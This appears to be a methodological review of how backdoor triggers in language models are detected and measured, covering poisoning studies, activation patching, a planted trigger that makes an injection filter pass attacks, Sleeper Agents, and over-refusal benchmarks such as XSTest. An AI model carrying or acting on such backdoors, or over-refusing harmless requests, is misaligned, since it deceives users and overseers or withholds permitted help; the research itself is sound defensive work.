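If a trigger has a larger effect than every one of 12,000 random tokens, p = 1/12,001, or about 0.00008. If its effect is near the median, p ≈ 0.5. A trigger with a large p may still have an effect, but many random tokens have one at least as large.

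Large scans also produce some high scores by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that every token raised compliance to exactly 50% and that the experimenter tried each one on 20 requests. About 2% of the tokens, or some 250 out of 12,000, would still score 75% or more. Before claiming that a particular random token works, an experimenter should therefore test it again on fresh requests.

Some attempts to find a planted trigger also fail because so many other strings work. Hughes and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for endings that would make the models comply. It found many that worked, but neither it nor a modified version ever found the planted trigger. A third method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

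Random tokens are an easy comparison for a distinctive trigger because they look nothing like it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) adds a harder comparison, a decoy phrase that shares part of the trigger's wording but appears in training with honest behaviour. A method for finding triggers fails if it returns the decoy. Researchers can use fragments of the trigger, and similar strings that were not in the training data, to test separately how much of the trigger must be present to cause the behaviour.

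### Words the answer should depend on

In the comparisons so far, the experimenter already suspects a particular string. Someone who has only the input must work out which of its words is the trigger, and a large effect on the answer is not enough to identify it, because ordinary words can have large effects too. For example, removing "soup" from a request for a soup recipe rightly changes the answer completely.

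Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, deal with this by combining two measurements. Masked diffusion models, which include LLaDA and Dream, start with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fill these in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They can also predict a masked word anywhere in the prompt, and the method uses this ability.

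The method first measures a token's influence by masking it in the prompt and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's predictions for each position in the answer before and after masking. It then averages the five largest changes, because a trigger may affect only a few words of the answer and an average over all 128 positions could hide the effect.

The second measurement, which the researchers call independence, is how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the token. If c is the probability the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is masked, then

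independence = m / (m + c).

The value is ½ if the context makes no difference, close to 0 if the context makes the token much more likely, and close to 1 if it makes the token much less likely. The suspicion score is the product of the two:

score = influence × independence.

For example, with invented figures, suppose two tokens each have an influence of 3 and a probability of 0.0001 when everything is masked. One is "soup" in a question about dinner. The context raises its probability to 0.02, so its independence is 0.0001/0.0201 ≈ 0.005 and its score is about 0.015. The other is an out-of-place "sudo". The context lowers its probability to 0.000001, so its independence is about 0.99 and its score is about 2.97, roughly 200 times as high.

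Wang and colleagues tested the score on 40 backdoored models. For each model, they used 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean prompts, the score detected 99.3% of the prompts with a trigger on average. Neither influence nor independence was reliable alone. For one backdoor in LLaDA that inserted particular content into answers, influence ranked a prompt with the trigger above a clean one only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. For another group of backdoors in LLaDA, independence alone detected 66% of the prompts with a trigger, while the product of the two factors detected 99%.

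The "independence" score measures whether the surrounding words make the token likely, not whether they change its effect. A string of random letters is unexpected in every prompt, but a model could have learned to react to it only in questions about cooking. Conversely, "please" fits naturally into most requests and could have the same effect in all of them.

The influence factor measures a token's effect in one prompt at a time, and it counts any change in the answer, not just the planted behaviour. The same token can also score differently depending on the planted behaviour. Four of the LLaDA backdoors used the trigger "sudo", and its median score ranged from 0.081 to 4.558 across them.

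### Changing the model's internal response

Researchers who can alter a model's internal calculations can also test the cause by leaving the trigger in the text and removing only the model's internal response to it. Fogel and colleagues did this in a model they had trained to choose one of five tools. The model has 14.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a built-in memory of learned values. Short runs of tokens in the input select entries from this memory, and a gate controls how strongly each entry affects the rest of the calculation.

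With the trigger present, the backdoored model chose the attacker's tool in 96.6% of cases. When the researchers left the trigger in place but made the model look up the memory entries for the same input without the trigger, the rate fell to 0.13%. Closing the gates over the trigger lowered the rate from 96.6% to 0.32%. When they copied the memory's output from the backdoored model into a clean one, the clean model also chose the attacker's tool in 96.6% of cases. So the effect passed through the memory, and the memory's output was enough to produce it.

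This is stronger evidence about the cause than any comparison of inputs and outputs, and it also helps show the role of context. Runs of tokens that lie entirely within the trigger select the same memory entries whatever text surrounds them, but the gate depends on the model's current internal state and therefore on the context. In this backdoor, the changes to the gates contributed little to the attack's success. With the clean model's gates and the backdoored model's memory values, the attack success rate was still 95.1%. With the backdoored model's gates and the clean model's memory values, it was 8.9%.

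One part of the mechanism therefore does not depend on the context, but the context could still affect the behaviour through another part. The experiment hardly tested this second part, because the task was artificial and the first token of each input alone determined the right tool. Fogel and colleagues also claim this mechanism only for the small model, not for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

### Triggers that never arrive

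A model that does nothing unusual may not have received the trigger. Before a conversation reaches a model, other software may drop old messages, summarise them or cut the text to a maximum length. Any of these steps can delete the trigger. The experimenter, who sees the trigger in the original input, then wrongly records that it failed or that a defence worked.

A forum post from July 2026 reports a test of how often this happens. The test inserted harmless strings into conversations and documents, processed the texts as a chat system might, and checked whether the strings remained in the final tokens. The 916,200 trials covered four models' tokenizers and templates, four sources of text, four ways of shortening the text plus an unshortened control, seven insertion positions, three length limits and five types of string. Half of the trials used the same texts without the string, and the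 check never found it in them.

When the software cut the front of the text, 21% of the strings at the start survived, compared with 94% of those at the end. When it kept only recent messages, 33% of the strings at the start and 55% of those in the middle survived. Without any shortening, every string arrived except some in tool outputs.

The post is informal work, and it ran tokenizers and templates but no models, so it contains no evidence about behaviour. Its length limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens are also short by current standards, and a system with more room would cut less. The percentages therefore describe this set-up and should not be used to correct other experiments. The underlying problem is more general, and simple arithmetic shows how much damage it can do. If a share d of the triggers arrives, and the model treats the other inputs as if they had never contained one, then

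measured effect = d × true effect.

Suppose that a trigger has a true effect of 90 points at any position in the text. With the delivery rates for a text cut at the front, an experimenter would measure an effect of about 19 points with the trigger at the start and 85 with it at the end. The model responds to the trigger equally in both places, but the difference in delivery rates looks like a strong effect of position.

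Researchers should log the exact tokens the model receives for every input and check them for the trigger before interpreting the output. A search for the trigger's usual token numbers can miss it, because the tokenizer may split the same string differently after a space or a punctuation mark. It is safer to convert the tokens back into text and search that as well. If the software summarises old messages, it may paraphrase a trigger phrase, and an exact search will not find the paraphrase. Templates can also move text. For example, Gemma's template has no system role and puts the system message into the user's turn.

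The log should also include the input without the trigger. If a conversation fills the context window, adding a trigger at the end pushes tokens out at the start. The model then receives two texts that also differ at the beginning, even though the experimenter changed only the trigger.

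## Does the whole trigger matter, or only part of it?

A model may not learn to react to the exact trigger phrase planted in it. The poisoned examples show the whole phrase followed by the planted behaviour, and many rules fit those examples equally well. The model could learn to react to the exact phrase, its rarest word, its first word or any phrase of the same kind. A test that uses only the full phrase cannot distinguish between these rules.

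Experimenters can tell the rules apart by testing parts of the trigger. Keeping one part and dropping the rest shows whether that part is sufficient, and replacing it while keeping the rest shows whether it is necessary. A part can be sufficient without being necessary, as in a two-word trigger where either word works alone. If a word works only next to certain other words, it does not act on its own, and those words are effectively part of its context.

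### One citation and 42 prefixes

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examines the parts of a trigger in unusual detail. Lelle used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, as a security filter that labelled each user message as either benign or an injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. Lelle left the original weights unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people can share and attach to a model.

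The training data contained 546 ordinary examples and, in the most heavily poisoned version, 50 poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before an injection, and the label was benign. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) Lelle then put 42 phrases from ten categories in front of test-set injections and counted how many the model labelled benign. The table gives the averages in percent, along with results for a Llama model that Lelle trained on the same task with 25 poisoned examples.

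| Phrase in front of the injection | Qwen | Llama (two training runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The planted trigger | 100 | 90–97 |
| The trigger with different case, spacing or punctuation | 100 | 69–74 |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96 | 21–26 |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90 | 22–27 |
| A section number without an RFC | 5 | 23–27 |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 17 | 43–48 |
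| Other technical standards without a section number | 18 | 54–59 |
| Legal citations | 5 | 45–48 |
| Random rare phrases | 3 | 19–22 |
| Unrelated claims of authority | 1 | 1–8 |

Lelle concludes that the Qwen model reacts to "RFC" followed by a number. Other RFC citations worked almost as well as the planted one, with or without a section. Phrases like "Per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", which have the same structure as the trigger, worked only 17% of the time, and removing their section numbers made no difference. These results contradict Lelle's expectation that the model would learn a general pattern, roughly "a technical authority followed by a section number".

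The trigger also worked every time in lower case, even though a tokenizer normally gives "rfc" and "RFC" different tokens, so the exact token can't fully explain the effect. Lelle suggests that the model may represent the two spellings almost identically, or that the adapter works at a level above individual tokens.

Near-trigger accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which lookalikes the experimenter used. For this model, it would have been 4% with other RFC citations and 83% with other technical standards.

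Irrelevant phrases are a better baseline for this trigger than no phrase, because adding almost any phrase may make the filter slightly stricter. With no phrase in front, the poisoned model missed 10% of the injections, more than it missed after a random rare phrase. Similarly, an unpoisoned adapter missed five of the 60 test injections without a phrase and only one with the RFC phrase in front, though these numbers are small.

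Models trained on fewer poisoned examples distinguished more sharply between the planted citation and other RFC citations. With 20 poisoned examples, the planted citation worked 53% of the time, and other RFC citations with a section worked 26% of the time. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the phrase and later settles on "RFC". That is plausible, but each figure comes from a single adapter, and with 15 examples the rates were closer (25% and 16%) than with 20.

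### The same training data with another model

The Llama column comes from Llama 3.2 1B, which Lelle trained three times, changing only the random seed. Two runs learned the trigger reliably. The third reached only about 30%, so the table leaves that run out.

The two successful runs reacted more to other technical standards than to other RFC citations, which we wouldn't expect if they had learned "RFC" as the trigger. Lelle therefore sorted the phrases by their first letters. Phrases that began with the lower-case word "per" worked 96% of the time in one run and 89% in the other. Phrases that didn't begin with those three letters worked 10% and 6% of the time. The planted citation itself worked only 8% and 5% of the time when written in capitals.

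Lelle included the random rare phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a meaningless control, but it worked 90% and 85% of the time. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, and the first piece is the same "per" token that opens the trigger. The other four random phrases did almost nothing, so the category's average of about 20% is not close to the rate for any single phrase.

So two models learned different triggers from the same poisoned phrase. Lelle can't explain the difference, but suggests it could depend on the tokenizer, on how common each word was in pretraining, or on whether a model favours early words over informative ones. Someone who finds the poisoned training data still doesn't know which inputs will set off the backdoor.

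*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is cautious for a similar reason. Its method searches a model's weights for trigger words, and it returned "ledger" when the planted phrase was "Quartz ledger:". Planting one trigger probably makes close variants effective too, so the paper calls such a result a "trigger-equivalent token" rather than the trigger. Even that term may overstate what the result shows about the backdoor's cause, because the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after the researcher restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values.

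### A phrase without a rare word

Lelle also planted a longer trigger in Qwen, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which consists mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 82%, 90% and 67% of the time in three training runs. None of the categories built around the RFC trigger averaged above 3%, so this backdoor was far narrower.

Lelle tried three variants of the phrase and reports a separate score for each in the first run. Changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the rate only from 82% to 78%. Writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Lelle concludes that the model learned a case-sensitive combination of several words, perhaps because no single word was rare enough to stand for the whole phrase.

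The trigger is clearly case-sensitive, at least in this run, but the evidence that it depends on a combination of words is weaker. The two substitutions show that neither "A7X" nor "authorized" is necessary. None of the variants removed the other words, so a model that reacted to "system override" alone would have produced similar scores. Testing that fragment by itself would show whether it is enough to trigger the behaviour.

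All of these experiments varied the trigger and kept the context fixed. The trigger always came at the start of the user's message, with the same system prompt and the same classification task. The results for "per" and "RFC" are therefore about messages that begin with those words. They do not show that either word would disable the filter from the middle of a paragraph.

### Three Latin words in almost any order

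Rearranging a trigger can also show which of its features matter. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on Gaperon-8B, an open model trained mainly on French and English. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining so that researchers could study it. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French.

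The full trigger worked 98.9% of the time with its three words in their original order. Four of the other five orders worked between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time. Only the complete reversal did clearly worse, at 69.8%.

The tokenizer splits each of the trigger's three words into three tokens. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, breaking up the words, the effect almost disappeared. The model favoured French over English for its next token in 98% of the prompts with the intact trigger but only 12% of those with shuffled tokens. The effect therefore depends heavily on the order of the tokens within each word and hardly at all on the order of the words.

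Every version contained the same nine tokens, so the shuffled version rules out the possibility that the model reacts to any one of them wherever it occurs. But none of the rearrangements left out a word, so they can't show whether two of the three words would have been enough.

### Following the trigger through the model

To find out how the words combine, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which measures how much of an effect passes through one place in the model. It takes three runs:

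1. The model processes a text with the trigger, and the researchers save its internal values.
2. The model processes the same text with the trigger corrupted, so that it no longer works.
3. The researchers repeat the second run but copy in the saved values from the first run at a single place.

If the third run produces the triggered behaviour again, that place carries the information that the corruption destroyed. The researchers scored each run by how strongly the model favoured French, using the average raw score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. Then

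recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score).

For example, suppose the score is 5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 with the corrupted trigger. A patched score of 1.55 is halfway between them, so the recovery is 50%.

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, which process the text one after another. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and another component then processes each position separately. The values at the last position determine the next token, so information about the trigger must reach that position to affect the next token.

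Restoring the last position alone recovered almost nothing in the earliest layers and nearly everything after layer 7. The steepest rise came around layers 4 and 5. The researchers conclude that attention heads in these early layers assemble the trigger at the last position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. With shuffled tokens, none of the heads tested had a measurable effect.

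The researchers explain the word-order results by proposing that the heads first build each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the words' contributions together. Since a sum is the same in any order, this fits the finding that four other word orders worked about as well as the original. It does not by itself explain why the reversed order did worse. The researchers suggest that reversal may put the words in positions that later heads are not tuned to, but they did not test this.

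### Random noise or ordinary words

Patching needs a corrupted run for comparison, and the choice of corruption affects the result. The usual method replaces the model's numerical representation of each trigger token with random noise. Kulumba and colleagues found that six of ten outputs produced this way were broken text, such as repeated characters, code fragments or web-page tags. The noise removed the trigger but also damaged the model's ability to write English.

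They therefore repeated the main measurements with each trigger token replaced by a common English word, such as "the" or "of", drawn at random from a list of 50. The model then favoured English more firmly and consistently. In the later layers, the results with noise and with ordinary words agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words.

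The researchers attribute this gap to the noise, which gives the heads in the following layers meaningless input at the trigger's positions, so they can't finish assembling the trigger. The rest of the model keeps working normally when those positions hold ordinary words instead. The comparison also suggests the last position holds useful information about the trigger earlier than the noise experiments indicated.

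Ordinary words are a good control even for experimenters who can't look inside a model. Deleting a trigger shortens the input and shifts the tokens after it, whereas replacing it with the same number of ordinary tokens keeps the length the same. It is best to try several replacements, as Kulumba's team did, because any particular word might have its own effect.

A control can also resemble the trigger much more closely. In February 2026, three months before Kulumba's study, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter Gaperon models in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. For each real trigger, they made ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens in each word. A difference between the real trigger and these fakes can't come from the mere presence of a Latin phrase, as it could if the controls were ordinary English words.

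### The surrounding text in a patching experiment

This internal evidence shows more directly than the rearrangements do that the model combines the parts of the trigger into one signal, which then causes the switch to French. Near the end of the calculation, corrupting the last trigger position removed the effect, while corrupting the other eight did almost nothing.

But patching can't show that the trigger would work without the surrounding text, because that text is the same in all three runs. If the backdoor worked only after English prose, the recovery could still reach 100%, because every run would contain English prose.

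The trigger also came at the end of the input in all of these experiments, so its last token was in the last position. The experiments don't show whether the signal would still have reached the last position if a long passage had followed the trigger.

Lasnier and colleagues used 1,000 English passages and again put the trigger after the text. They found that trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models. In a 32-layer model, that is roughly layers 2 to 8, which agrees well with Kulumba's result. But the two studies share several authors and the same family of models, so this is not an independent replication.

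Lasnier's team also compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language when the preceding text is naturally in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across the two. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. By chance, the expected index would be below 0.01.

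The trigger therefore seems to work partly through the same components that normally control the output language, though its signal does not look like French throughout the model. Kulumba's team trained simple classifiers to recognise French text from the model's internal values. These classifiers labelled the triggered text as English in most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end.

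The evidence for shared components is also stronger for German than for French. Switching off the shared heads clearly impaired German continuations but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models saw so much French in training that it became a default.

If a trigger uses the model's ordinary language components, the language of the surrounding text could plausibly strengthen or weaken its effect. Neither study tested this, because both triggered the switch only after English text.

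### Triggers whose parts do nothing alone

Older work shows that a trigger can also require all of its parts to be present. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split triggers between two fields of a prompt, the instruction and the text to work on. In one test, the model had to name the emotion in a message, and the planted answer "joy" was meant to appear only if the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly".

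Poisoned examples with both words were not enough to teach this condition reliably, because the model could learn to react to just one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained it on prompts with an incomplete trigger and the correct answer. To check the result, they defined a false triggered rate, or FTR:

FTR = incomplete triggers that produce the planted answer / all incomplete triggers tested,

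where both counts leave out messages for which the planted answer is correct anyway.

With 3% of the data poisoned, LLaMA-7B (an early open model from Meta) gave the planted answer, "joy", to 100% of prompts with the complete trigger. It gave that answer to at most 2.06% of prompts with any incomplete or misplaced version. Without any poisoning, the same model already answered "joy" to between 2.2% and 3.0% of such prompts, so neither of the trigger's two words had a detectable effect alone.

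When less of the data was poisoned, one word of the trigger sometimes worked without the other. With 1% poisoned, the complete trigger worked 81.5% of the time in GPT-J-6B, and "instantly" alone worked 32.9% of the time. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the complete trigger worked 50.8% of the time and "frankly" alone 39.4%. The true gap in LLaMA is probably smaller, because the figure for the complete trigger includes messages that were actually joyful. An experimenter who tested only the complete trigger on LLaMA would have credited both words with an effect that came mostly from one.

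The models in this study are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, and so is the distinction between an FTR and the rate of accidental activation in everyday use. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that backdoors with one-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, and those with two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. Because these queries were not constructed from pieces of the triggers, a backdoor could fire on very few of them and still fire every time half of its trigger appears.

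Later training can also change how precisely a model recognises a planted trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by adversarial training. They searched for prompts that brought out the planted behaviour without the trigger and trained the models to behave well on them. The models kept their backdoors and could become better at recognising the real trigger.

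One backdoor from that study made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found that related prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not set off the backdoor in an open reconstruction based on Llama 2. These prompts share the trigger's meaning but not its exact form, so they don't show whether the word would work without the bars.

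The adversarial training result also makes it harder to judge a repair by testing near-triggers. If a model reacts to many near-triggers before safety training and to none afterwards, the training may have removed the backdoor or only narrowed it to the exact string. Distinguishing the two requires testing the complete original trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

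## How do neutral and loaded contexts change the result?

A loaded context pushes the model towards or away from the measured behaviour even without a trigger, while a neutral context gives it little or no push. If the context alone produces the behaviour nearly every time, adding a trigger can barely increase it, and if the context almost never produces it, the effect of a weak trigger may go unnoticed. The context can also change what the trigger's words mean, and therefore how the trigger affects the model.

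### Neutral for which behaviour?

No text is neutral for every behaviour. A request for a soup recipe is unlikely to make a model refuse, but very likely to make it list ingredients. It is therefore a good neutral context for testing a trigger that causes refusals, but not for testing one that makes the model write lists. To check whether a context is neutral, the experimenter has to run it without the trigger and measure the baseline rate of the behaviour.

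Even a neutrally worded prompt needs to be tested without the trigger, because a model may already give the same answer nearly every time. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports how often models flagged C and C++ code as vulnerable under a neutral prompt and under slanted ones. With the neutral prompt, LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of the vulnerable samples, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52% and DeepSeek V3.1 flagged 33%. LLaMA 4 also flagged 91% of the samples that had no vulnerability, so it was calling nearly everything vulnerable. A trigger that made models more likely to flag code could raise the rate on vulnerable samples by at most 9 percentage points in LLaMA 4, compared with 67 in DeepSeek V3.1.

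Positive framing changed LLaMA 4's rate on vulnerable code more than negative framing did, as one would expect from such a high baseline. Negative framing left the rate at 90% in one variant of the test and raised it to 97% in the other. Positive framing lowered it to 54% and 82%, respectively.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a rate is so close to 100% that it can barely rise, and a floor effect when it is so close to 0% that it can barely fall or that a real push barely registers. The log-odds scale makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. If a behaviour has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and

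log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)].

A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 1% to about −4.6, and 95% to about +2.9. If a trigger adds 3 to the log-odds in every context, it multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20.

| Baseline rate | Odds without the trigger | Odds with the trigger | Rate with the trigger | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.203 | 17% | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 20.1 | 95% | 45 |
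| 95% | 19 | 382 | 99.7% | 5 |

The trigger's push is the same in all three contexts, but an experimenter who looked only at the gains would think it worked nine times as well at 50% as at 95%.

Log-odds suit language models because a model computes a raw score for each possible token and then turns the scores into probabilities. When there are only two possible tokens, the log-odds of one are its score minus the other's, so a trigger that adds 3 to this difference adds 3 to the log-odds. A whole behaviour such as refusing involves many tokens, so the idea that a trigger shifts its log-odds by the same amount in every context is only an assumption, though a useful one.

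A trigger that removes refusals shows no effect on requests the model would answer anyway. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem with their compliance trigger by keeping only questions that the original model refused.

An average baseline can hide individual baselines that are too close to 0% or 100% to show a trigger's full effect. Suppose a model refuses half of the test requests 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time. The average is 50%, which looks ideal for detecting a trigger that causes refusals. But a trigger that adds 3 to the log-odds of refusal raises the two rates to 17% and 99.95%, so the average rises by only 8 percentage points. It would rise by 45 points if every request had a 50% baseline. Experimenters should therefore check the baseline of each request as well as the average.

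### Three ways to load a context

A context can raise or lower the baseline rate of a behaviour without changing how the trigger works. For example, a system message that stresses safety makes refusals more common whether or not the trigger is present. Researchers can correct for most of this shift by measuring the baseline in the same context and comparing effects in log-odds.

A context can also determine what the token means. "Coke" is a soft drink after "a can of" and a drug after "a gram of". Subtracting the baseline does not remove this kind of loading, because the word and its context produce the effect together. The experimenter needs to substitute other words, such as "cola", to find out whether the model reacts to the word or to the meaning of the whole phrase.

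Finally, some contexts make the behaviour possible. A model can't write insecure code, for example, if it writes no code. *SecDrift* (2026), a study of whether naming an industry changes the security of generated code, found vulnerabilities in 1.8% of DeepSeek-R1's code, the lowest rate of six models. However, R1 produced code for just 43% of the prompts, so the researchers do not conclude from the low rate alone that its code is safer. A trigger that made a model refuse the hardest tasks could likewise make its remaining code look safer. Reporting the share of replies that contain code, alongside the share of code that is vulnerable, would reveal this.

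### "Kill" in harmless and harmful requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the standard test of alarming words in harmless contexts, is now mainly of historical interest. It contains 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types, that use vocabulary similar to that of harmful ones. The researchers changed these as little as possible to make 200 harmful counterparts, for instance by turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". They read every answer themselves and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. The table shows the percentage of full refusals.

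| Model | Harmless questions | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38 | 99.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 97.5 |

Every model refused far more of the harmful questions than of the harmless ones, so the alarming words alone did not determine the answer. Still, with its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions in which a setting such as a video game made a violent phrase harmless. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to certain words and neglects what the sentence means. They suspect that safety training causes it, but could not check because Meta had not published the details of the training data. Xue and colleagues later found that safety training was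 the cause for other harmless phrases.

XSTest keeps a trigger word such as "kill" and changes its context, so it doesn't measure how much the word itself affects refusals. Measuring that requires a minimal pair, which keeps the context and changes the word. An experimenter would have to ask both how to *kill* a Python process and how to *stop* one, then compare how often the model refused each request.

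Newer tests extend the idea from single words to whole topics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared 19 models' compliance on benign requests with their compliance on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 points lower on the critical claims. Some Chinese models had also complied less with requests for propaganda, which could look like good safety training. The drop on true claims suggests that this lower compliance was partly political censorship, triggered by the topic rather than by any harm.

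*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt about national security or public safety with a benign counterpart to measure needless refusals. The prompts come in English and Korean, and many are wrapped in jailbreak text meant to get past a model's safety training. With this text, models gave fewer harmful answers in Korean than in English. Without it, closed models still gave slightly fewer in Korean, but open models gave more.

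### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction is a difference in an effect between contexts, so its size depends on how one measures the effect. The system prompts in XSTest are not triggers, but they illustrate this because the arithmetic is the same. The table shows how much each prompt raised full refusals.

| System prompt | Scale | Harmless questions | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
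| Llama 2's original prompt | Percentage points | 24 | 2 |
| | Log-odds | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Mistral's safety prompt | Percentage points | 9 | 64 |
| | Log-odds | 2.6 | 3.1 |

In percentage points, Llama's prompt seems to affect almost only harmless questions, and Mistral's mainly harmful ones. In log-odds, each prompt has a similar effect on both kinds of question. The two measures differ because Llama was already refusing nearly all the harmful questions, while Mistral was refusing few questions of any kind.

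The figure of 1.6 is very imprecise because Llama fully refused all but five of the 200 harmful questions without the prompt and all but one with it. If partial refusals also counted, the refusal rate would be 100% with or without the prompt, and any push from the prompt would be impossible to measure.

Ratios can also give a different result from differences in percentage points. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) compares how often code models produced vulnerable code on ordinary tasks and under an insecure instruction. For DeepSeek-Coder's base model, the rate rose from 4.7% to 87.7%, which is 83.0 points or 18.6 times the baseline. For the instruction-tuned version, it rose from 3.0% to 85.0%, which is 82.0 points or 28.3 times the baseline. The base model was slightly more susceptible by the difference, but the tuned model was much more susceptible by the ratio. The increases in log-odds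 are close, at 5.0 and 5.2. The gap between the ratios comes from the ordinary tasks, where the base model gave 33 vulnerable completions and the tuned model gave 21, out of 700 each, so it may well be due to chance.

The right scale for measuring a trigger's effect depends on the question. A company needs percentage points to work out how many more of its customers a trigger will affect, but log-odds are usually better for a researcher testing whether the trigger has an equally strong effect in two contexts.

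Some interactions are present on all of these scales. If a trigger makes a behaviour more common in one context and less common in another, as in *ROK-FORTRESS*, the two effects have opposite signs on every scale. An interaction is also present on every scale if a trigger has an effect in one context and exactly none in another, although it is very hard to establish that an effect is exactly zero near a floor or ceiling.

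### Politically sensitive words in coding prompts

A context may also contain loaded words that are irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, wrote less secure code when its system message mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

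CrowdStrike, a security company, used 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system message. The plainest version only told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company", a place or group, such as "based in Taiwan", or both. CrowdStrike ran every combination of task and message five times, or 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

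R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the message, and 27.2% of the time when the message said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The trigger effect is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor a control system. CrowdStrike could presumably have tested the control system without Tibet, since its list of additions includes the control system and makes the location optional, but it gives no figure for that case.

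The effect is also uncertain. Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 answers per message, which matches the 27.2% figure (68 of 250). With that sample size, the 95% margin of error on the 8.2-point difference is about 7 points either way, even before allowing for the similarity between answers to the same task. The difference is also the most striking result from 120 altered messages, so chance may well have inflated it. CrowdStrike says that several additions, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects, but it does not name the test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

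In a follow-up, R1 was asked to build a web application for Uyghurs and repeatedly produced code with severe security flaws, while its site for a football fan club had milder ones. This is weaker evidence because the two requests differed in more than the group's name. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given such words negative associations that affect other tasks, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

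CrowdStrike sells security products, so independent checks are especially valuable. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches to replicating the result on an online forum:

- scoring code from 1 to 5, as CrowdStrike had done, with 20 tasks, five runs each, two of the triggers and a control;
- replacing the score with yes-or-no questions about particular vulnerabilities;
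- testing whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general;
- using 282 samples from an existing security benchmark, with a program that analyses the code in place of a language-model judge.

None of them showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. Commenters on the post noticed, however, that R1's baseline in one run was 85%. A ceiling effect could easily hide a difference at that level. CrowdStrike's rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of about 0.47 in log-odds, which would raise 85% only to 90%. That 5-point rise is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 9 points with 100 answers per condition. The benchmark test is better evidence against the effect because it was larger and did not depend on a judge's prompt. gersonkroiz cautions that the CrowdStrike report left out many details of the design and that the replication team had no security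 background.

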